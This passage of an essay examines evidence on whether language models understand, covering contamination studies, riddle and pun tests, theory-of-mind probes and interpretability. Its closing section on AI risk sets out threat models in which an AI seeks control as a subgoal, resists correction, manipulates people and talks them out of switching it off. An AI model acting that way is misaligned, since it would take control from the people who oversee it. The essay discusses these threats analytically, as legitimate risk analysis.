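| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.325 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
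| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

A tester who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model understands should raise that to 69% after a pass if *c* is 0, but only to 30% if *c* is 0.5. Even a 10% chance of memorisation nearly halves the likelihood ratio, because it nearly doubles the small chance that a model without understanding would pass.

Unlike a pass, a failure is equally strong evidence whatever *c* is. A model fails only if memory doesn't supply the answer, so the factor (1 − *c*) appears in both probabilities and cancels. This leaves a ratio of (1 − *s*)/(1 − *g*), or 1/9 with these figures. An expert who tries a famous puzzle can therefore learn a lot from a failure but very little from a pass.

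### Twins and altered versions

Researchers estimate *c* by comparing a model's results on old questions with its results on new ones of equal difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance.

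Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems, as would be expected if they had memorised them. The leading models of the time showed hardly any gap. Their developers might have cleaned the training data better, or the models might have been able to solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

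If memory is the only difference between the two sets, *c* is roughly the gap in solve rates divided by the failure rate on new problems. For a model that solves 56% of the old problems and 50% of the new ones, *c* would be 0.06/0.50, or 0.12. That is an average over thousands of problems, and *c* is probably much higher for a riddle that appears on hundreds of websites.

Other researchers altered standard tasks so that the usual answer became wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and other models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 also usually passed a separate test of whether it understood the changed rule, so misreading the instructions can't explain most of its drop in performance. The models seem to have had some general ability to do the tasks, but also a habit of giving the usual answer.

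*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) became the best-known study of this kind. Its researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 new sets of names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on average, and the researchers concluded that language models don't truly reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this explained half of those 8 cases. They didn't retest the study's most dramatic result, in which one added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

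### How far the effect persists

Stronger models now handle many of these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models it tested. Distracting material in the problems caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

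*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of the drop may have occurred because the indirect wording was harder to follow.

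Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this difficulty by controlling what the models saw. He made 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed which answer was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could only guess. Training on the hidden answers raised the accuracy of two open models by 3 to 11 points. Almost all of the gain remained when he paraphrased the tasks, and some remained when he kept only their structure. The size of the gain depends on how heavily he exposed the models, so it is weak evidence about commercial ones. The experiment does show that rewording a question isn't enough to remove the advantage of having trained on its answer.

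The largest recent effects come from altered versions of famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often confidently repeating the original puzzle's solution.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a hundred people on real riddles and altered versions of them. In one of the real riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. The models solved 84.9% of the 30 real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while the people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered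 ones.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Memory can therefore cause failures too, and the formula's result for failures holds only if the remembered answer is right.

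These figures probably understate what the best current systems can do, because all nine models answered without extended reasoning and newer models have come out since. The question "How is this possible?" also invites a clever answer. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a plain answer to most of the altered riddles, so the weakness isn't universal.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them online. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder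 explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

According to Scientific American, the two mathematicians who found the solutions had set out to search the literature, and one of them had accurately described the problems as "listed as open". The search was useful, but as evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics, the ten solutions had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". That was an overcorrection, because learning that a claim is empty only justifies returning to the credence one had before hearing it, and going lower requires some other reason.

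Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning, a student named Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used a language model to solve problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so more than two thirds of the 13 answers were not new.

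In May, by contrast, the model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and the disproof used tools from a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to it. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". OpenAI's mass release of proofs in October covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that three of the proofs had been withdrawn within days.

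Weil's post and the later announcements could all fit the headline "AI solves open Erdős problems". But *c* was practically 1 for Weil's post and close to 0 in the unit distance case. A reader can't tell from the headline whether *c* is high or low, and even the experts sometimes needed several hours to find out.

### How a prober can check

The easiest check is to change the puzzle so that the stock answer becomes wrong, and to ask both versions several times. A model that passes only the original is probably repeating an answer from its training data. The tester can also use the method of Fascendini and colleagues, which is to see whether the model can complete the question from its opening words. If it can, the question is no longer a useful test, but failing to complete it doesn't rule out reworded copies in the training data.

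Using questions from after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, rules out exact copies as long as the model can't search the web, but the questions may still follow old templates. They also have to stay private. Zhang and colleagues had to send their new problems to the companies whose models they tested, so they kept a few back in case the rest leaked.

Unpublished research is better still. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers that were neither public nor easy to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access. It still solved 46 without access, even though many problems depend on formulas from the literature that the question doesn't supply. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised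 large parts of that literature. They can't rule out leaks, since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But leaks can't account for the cases where Astra's answer differed from the specialist's and turned out to be right.

Unsolved problems, such as the one in "Claude's Cycles", best rule out leaked answers, because there is no answer to leak into the training data. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 Erdős conjectures that were open in August 2026 and accepted only computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. A low score on this test is weak evidence about understanding, since nearly all mathematicians would score zero.

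This test also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may train on those proofs. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

### Adapting a remembered answer

The formula treats memory as an alternative to understanding. Many mathematicians and physicists would object, because they too learn methods from papers and then adapt them. Most of the problems in "TheoPhysEval" call for this kind of adaptation, and Chandra and colleagues note that supervisors often set such exercises for new graduate students. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on the unit distance result. He said that the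 model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new but "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

The objection is valid, and the formula can account for it. *c* should cover only answers that a model could repeat without significant changes. If the model has to choose a remembered method and adapt it correctly, *s* and *g* apply instead, and the tester has to estimate how often a system without understanding would make the right changes.

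One of the physics problems concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from the paper that are valid only in five dimensions, much as other models gave the old answer to the cowboy riddle. Astra correctly adapted the formulas to four dimensions, a task that had taken one of the paper's authors about a day.

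A model can adapt a published answer correctly and still generalize only narrowly. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on copies of some test items helped with other items from the same test but mostly not with related tests. A prober can look for this limit by making successive changes to a published question and noting when the model starts to fail.

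## Whether passing a probe means understanding

Even if a model answers a new question correctly without relying on a memorized answer, the question may not test what the expert thinks it tests. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s because they also try to measure things that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a thing a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct.

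In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test measures anxiety, patients with anxiety disorders should score high, and so should people whose friends describe them as tense. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such predictions a nomological network, and argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

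### What the joke test assumes

Hinton's criterion is that a machine which can explain a joke understands quite a lot. For this to hold, explaining jokes must draw on understanding, so that systems that understand more explain jokes better. It must not be possible to explain a joke well without understanding, for example by relying on a familiar phrase or a hint from the tester. Systems that explain jokes well must also do well at related tasks, such as noticing when a sentence isn't a joke.

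People also have to agree on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. "Understanding" has the same problem, since some people use it to mean reliable performance and others use it to mean the right inner workings.

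### Clever Hans and Eliza

Passing a test doesn't show understanding if something else is enough to pass it. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Questioners made a tiny involuntary movement when the tapping reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw it. In the earlier demonstrations, the questioners had all known the answers. Hinton also knew the answer to his "oxy moron" joke when he gave ChatGPT a hint.

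Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, the 1960s chatbot that gave the Eliza effect its name, played a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's sentence into a question. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. No question in these conversations required knowledge that the user hadn't just supplied. A therapist can say very little about the world without seeming odd, so Eliza's lack of knowledge rarely showed.

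Jones and Bergen's version of the Turing test included Eliza itself as a control for this. Eliza's 23% success rate gives an idea of how far keyword rules alone can get.

### Formal tests of humour

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) built a test of humour from *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest for readers. Models had to find the caption that belonged to a cartoon, choose the better of two captions, and explain why a caption was funny. The researchers later added results for GPT-4, which worked from written descriptions of the cartoons. As a control, they trained a smaller model on the captions alone.

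| Task | Model without the cartoon | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the cartoon's own caption among five | 19.4% | 84.5% | 94.0% |
| Pick the caption that the public rated higher | 59.4% | 73.3% | 83.7% |
| Pick the caption that the magazine's editors chose | 64.5% | 68.2% | 64.6% |

On the matching task, the model without the cartoon did no better than chance, so success requires connecting the caption to the scene in some way. But the same model predicted the editors' choices as well as people did. A high score at picking the funnier caption is therefore almost no evidence that a model gets the joke, even though the task sounds demanding. The human scores are rough, since they come from three people connected with the project.

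The explanation task is closest to Hinton's criterion. Judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of pairs. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption expresses a dislike of modern architecture. GPT-4 mistook the hole for the modern architecture. But judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's 93% of the time, so models were improving quickly. The judges' choices also depended partly on taste. In most of the few cases where they all preferred GPT-4's explanation, it made the same point as the human one in a different style.

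These results are now outdated, but researchers still use the tasks. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) tests the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on text versions of the matching and ranking tasks.

None of these tasks checks whether a model would also explain a joke that isn't there. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested this with puns in *Pun Unintended*. Many puns in the usual test set follow a few patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Of the 173 test sentences that contained one of six such patterns, 171 were puns, so a model could do well by recognising the pattern. They built a new set in which only half the sentences with these patterns were puns. When GPT-4o called a sentence a pun, it was right about 98% of the time on the old set and 80% on the new one.

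They also ruined 200 puns by changing the word that carries the double meaning. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" in turn with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" and "tick". GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, correctly rejected only 33% of the ruined puns that used a similar-sounding phrase, like "brag gone", where random guessing would get 50%. It did best, at 59%, when the replacement was a synonym of the hidden word, like "prolong". The models rejected more than 80% of random ordinary sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun. The researchers suspect that the models were repairing the puns as they read them.

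This suggests a control for Hinton's joke. He could have asked ChatGPT, in a separate conversation, about the sentence "Fox News is a taxi moron." If it had explained that sentence just as confidently, its explanation of the original would have been weak evidence that it understood anything. It would be best to ask whether the sentence contains a joke, because asking ChatGPT to explain the joke implies that there is one. Zangari and Marcuzzo think some of the models' false alarms may be due to their tendency to agree with users.

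The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Zangari and Marcuzzo also used one prompt style, designed for a Llama model, for all seven. They acknowledge that some of the altered sentences may be accidental puns.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of why tests that work for people can fail for machines. When someone correctly defines a haiku, we usually conclude that they know what one is. This inference works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem.

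In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must equal *f*\*. A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the concept right. But a language model might have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on the keystone and is wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

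They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, gave a good account of the ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. Across all the models, when the definition was right, these were the failure rates on tasks that used the concept:

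| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which makes it look worse than it is. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects to the doubling, but it also halves the other two rates, which the researchers apparently hadn't doubled. Its better objection is that the study has no human comparison group. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and counts the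 result as some evidence that models generalise badly.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint that defining a concept is too easy a test, so they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with a keystone. This only modestly improved its chance of getting ten more right. But ten in a row is a hard standard. A model that gets each example right 72% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 4% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would do so only about 60% of the time.

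They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini's did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another automatic test, in which each model graded its own answers to questions it had written.

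The most useful result for an informal prober is the gap between defining a concept and using it. Explaining a joke tests the first ability, and Hinton's choice of it is natural because it is such a good test of understanding in people. To find out whether a model's explanation means what a person's would, a tester should next ask the model to use the idea, for example by writing another sentence that works the same way.

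### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In one classic test, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen inside, reads the label. The child or model has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. In 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a paper suggesting that this ability may have emerged spontaneously in language models. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) gives his results as 40% correct for GPT-3 and 95% for GPT-4.

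The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon made small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. To account for this kind of problem, Kosinski's published version of 2024 paired each false-belief story with versions in which the character knew the truth, and gave credit only if a model got all eight versions right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. The stricter scoring lowered the figure, but a model that had only learned to give the false-belief answer would have scored zero.

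Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of them but did badly at recognising faux pas. Follow-up questions suggested that it could work out what the speaker didn't know but avoided committing to an answer. A model can therefore fail a test of social understanding because it answers cautiously.

Wright, a journalist, also tried his own probe. He told ChatGPT that a teacher had humiliated a student in class, and asked what a classmate who was attracted to the student's girlfriend would feel. ChatGPT answered schadenfreude and explained why, which convinced Wright that language models have cognitive empathy, another name for theory of mind. But a rival's humiliation is a well-known cause of schadenfreude, so the answer doesn't require much tracking of anyone's mind. An Ullman-style change, such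 as making the classmate absent that day, would be a better test.

Wright also asked only what the classmate felt. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, distinguish naming a mental state from using it to predict what someone will do. In one story from SimpleToM, one of their tests, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the tin or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right about the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so its errors were systematic. Presumably it predicted behaviour from facts that only the reader knew, even though it had just answered correctly that the characters didn't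 know them.

Much of this gap disappeared when the prompt reminded the model of the character's mental state, which raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the model's accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models can do more than ordinary prompting shows, but they don't claim that the models had the missing knowledge all along. The three models they tested are far smaller than the leading models, so the percentages don't apply to the leading ones. But a tester who asks only what a character thinks, as Wright did, can't detect such a gap in any model.

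### Whether formal benchmarks do better

A formal test has a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
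- 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity;
- 32.4% included a comparison with people;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty;
- 12.3% drew all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% drew some of them that way.

Nearly every paper in the review had a weakness in at least one area. However, two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid as a test of school maths. They are more cautious about treating a score on it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

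Formal benchmarks are clearly better than informal probes at estimating how often a model succeeds, because a thousand questions give a much more precise estimate than one. But if a shortcut can solve them all, the score only measures how well the shortcut works. Critics can also examine benchmarks. Zangari and Marcuzzo could discover the "never die" pattern because the sentences had been published, whereas nobody can now find out how ChatGPT would have responded to a version of Hinton's joke altered to ruin it.

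Formal tests also lose validity when people prepare for them. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), practice and coaching raise a person's score on parts of an IQ test but make the score a poorer predictor of performance on other tasks. The problem is probably worse for language models, because developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a person can be coached. A tester could combine the strengths of formal and informal tests by inventing a question, writing a ruined version of it and a task that uses the same idea, and deciding how to score the answers before giving the model any of the three.

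### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Hinton also argues that training a model to predict text well forces it to understand. If he is right, it matters less whether the tests measure understanding, because the way the models learn already gives a reason to expect it.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, he writes that he spends much of his time in research meetings saying whatever a problem reminds him of. This is often useful, but he finds it different from stopping to reason carefully. He suspects that Hinton is so habitually focused that he doesn't recognise shallow thinking as distinct, and so credits chatbots with something they aren't doing.

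A language-processing researcher who replied to the post defended Hinton. The researcher argued that a system has to keep track of who did what to whom to converse sensibly, or even to use pronouns correctly, and that this is already a kind of model of the world. Another reader objected that Hinton simply asserts that understanding is the only way to predict well.

Hinton's argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, because some text, such as the next line of a new proof, is very hard to predict without following the reasoning. But no model predicts perfectly, and Gelman's example of meetings suggests that much of human language needs only shallow association. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect more understanding as prediction improves, but it can't establish how much a particular model understands. BERT's success with telltale words shows that training can reward a shortcut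 for as long as it works.

In *Further Trouble in Hinton City*, Marcus argues from AI systems' failures. He cites a study in which trivial changes, such as rearranging the options in a multiple-choice test, affected models' scores enough to change their rankings. He reasons that such changes would not matter to a system with deep understanding. He also shows an AI system's failed attempt to draw a one-handed game controller. Someone else got an image generator to draw one, but with a 245-word prompt. Such failures are good evidence against reliable understanding in the systems that make them. They are weaker evidence against Hinton's view of how training works, since a system can understand some things and be erratic about others.

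The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it couldn't help. They define meaning as the relation between language and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. Text contains only the language, so in their view a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

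The octopus argument has held up poorly as a forecast about performance, because language models now give sensible advice about situations they have never seen. The octopus also had far less to learn from than a model trained on much of what people have written about bears. The argument is harder to refute as a claim about inner workings, since it follows largely from the definition of meaning. It applies only to systems that learn from text alone, and many current models also learn from images.

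### Evidence from inside the model

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If many students fail a maths test because they misread the questions, a low score may not mean that a student is bad at maths. The obvious way to see how a language model arrives at an answer is to read the reasoning it writes beforehand.

That reasoning is not a reliable record, according to researchers quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the written steps in leading open models barely affected their answers to maths questions. Kambhampati thinks the models mostly retrieve and combine approximate matches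 from their training data, and that the written steps help them do this, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the company's model reasons "like a human would". He dismisses a well-known critical study from Apple as the result of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The solutions to famous problems in 2026 make it hard to believe that models only imitate reasoning, but they don't show that a model's written steps describe how it reached its answer.

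Researchers can get more direct evidence by tracing the model's computation. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the answer roughly while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used. This is a serious problem for any probe that treats a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached its answer.

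The same research found evidence of planning. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it selected "rabbit" as a possible final word before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit" instead. A prober who saw only the finished couplet couldn't have told whether the model had planned the rhyme or chosen it only at the end of the line. Tracing can therefore settle some questions that conversation can't, but even for short prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and people needed hours to interpret that part.

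How much a model's method matters depends on what its answer will be used for. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. That is reasonable for a proof that a computer can check. Melanie Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people also need to trust models when nobody can check their answers.

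## From understanding to danger

Even if a probe survives all these objections, it shows only that a machine understands something. To see how much that should change someone's estimate of AI risk, it helps to split the risk into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

"Arrival" here means that very capable AI exists by some chosen date. A good answer to a riddle is mainly evidence about the first factor, because it suggests that machines are further along than the tester thought. It is almost no evidence about the second, since a machine with dangerous aims would answer the riddle as well as one with harmless aims.

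*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a finer split with the same structure. Its steps are that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), and that it is then either badly aligned, meaning that it doesn't aim at what people want (p₃), or well aligned but unwilling to let people correct it (p₄). The result is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Factoring out p₁ leaves the second factor, p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]. Hinton's riddle about fading paint gives some information about p₁ but almost none about p₃ or p₄.

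Multiplying conditional probabilities this way doesn't require the steps to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of a similar calculation. But the product omits any path that bypasses the first event, which in the two-factor split means a catastrophe caused by AI that isn't very capable.

### How far a probe can raise the estimate

Suppose someone thinks that arrival is 50% likely and that catastrophe would follow 10% of the time, which puts their estimate of the risk at 5%. A probe with a likelihood ratio of 3 for arrival would raise the odds of arrival from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the risk to 7.5%. If the probe made arrival certain, the risk would be 10%, so an answer that bears only on arrival can at most double this person's estimate.

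Anyone who moves from 5% to 50% must therefore have changed the second factor too. If they now consider arrival certain, their second factor rose from 10% to 50%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If they put arrival at 75%, their second factor rose to 67%, which takes a ratio of 18. They should be able to say what that evidence was. The same applies to Hinton, who told an audience in October 2023, "My guess is that they will take over", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). If he meant that a takeover was more likely than not, his second factor was above 50%.

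The limit is much higher for people who start out thinking that arrival is unlikely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the probability at 0.4% by multiplying a series of conditional probabilities. The estimate is for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a high bar. Someone who accepted that figure could in principle multiply their estimate of the risk by 250 without changing the second factor, though a single probe with a ratio of 3 would only raise the probability of arrival from 0.4% to 1.2%. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so ChatGPT could reasonably move him further than it moved people who already expected such AI soon.

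The two factors are also linked through timing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the date of superintelligence and its chance of causing a catastrophe separately, but also discusses how quickly alignment research would reduce the danger. If such research helps, early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival. Suppose the 50% chance of arrival is split into 25% early, with a 14% chance of catastrophe, and 25% late, with a 6% chance. The total risk is still 5%. If a probe shifts the chances of arrival to 60% early and 15% late, the risk becomes 9.3%, compared with 7.5% if timing made no difference. Certainty of early arrival would raise it to 14% instead of 10%, which is still far below 50%.

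### Copies, control and manipulation

Hinton has offered three arguments that could change the second factor. One is that digital copies of a model share what they learn. This mostly concerns capability, because pooled learning makes AI improve faster. It also affects control. In a talk that Brown reports, Hinton said that digital intelligences don't die when a piece of hardware does. People could not stop such a system by destroying one machine.

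But copying also helps developers, who can test one copy to learn about all the others and can correct every copy at once. Faults spread the same way. Whether copying makes catastrophe more or less likely therefore depends on whether developers find the faults before the copies do serious harm, which testing a model with a joke can't show.

His argument about control is more direct. He expects that someone will give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and said in 2023 that some versions of ChatGPT could already do so. Such a system would soon notice that control, which he calls "a very good subgoal", makes its other goals easier to reach. This is true of almost any goal, so the danger exists even if nobody builds a machine that wants power for its own sake.

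The argument from understanding to danger assumes that a system pursues goals over time and recognises that control would help. It also assumes that the system finds the benefit greater than the drawbacks, including the chance of getting caught, and has no other aim that rules out taking control. Understanding supports only the premise that the system would see that control is useful. Plenty of people know that money and influence are useful for almost anything and still don't seize them. When Claude worked on Knuth's problem about loops of arrows, it set itself a long series of subgoals, all of them mathematical. This is only slightly reassuring, because more control would hardly have helped it find the loops.

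Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, questioned a different part of Hinton's forecast after his October lecture. She wondered whether future AI might take people's side because it found them interesting, just as a person can interest someone cleverer by knowing something that person doesn't. Her suggestion addresses the fear of extinction better than the fear of losing control, since an AI could find people fascinating and still want to run their affairs.

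Understanding plays a larger role in Hinton's third argument, which is that a system that understands people should be better at manipulating them. He told *60 Minutes* that AI would be very convincing because it would have learned from every novel and from "all the books by Machiavelli". Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, connects this to Hinton's fear that AI would talk people out of switching it off. Brown quotes him as saying that even if such systems can't pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

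A probe like Agüera y Arcas's playground story is relevant here because someone who can follow what Lucy thinks about Mateo has part of what a manipulator needs. But its effect on the risk estimate is limited. Suppose the 10% second factor consists of a 20% chance that very capable AI has dangerous aims and a 50% chance that it then succeeds. If skill with people raises the chance of success to 75%, the second factor becomes 15%. If it makes success certain, the second factor becomes 20%, and raising it further requires evidence about the system's aims.

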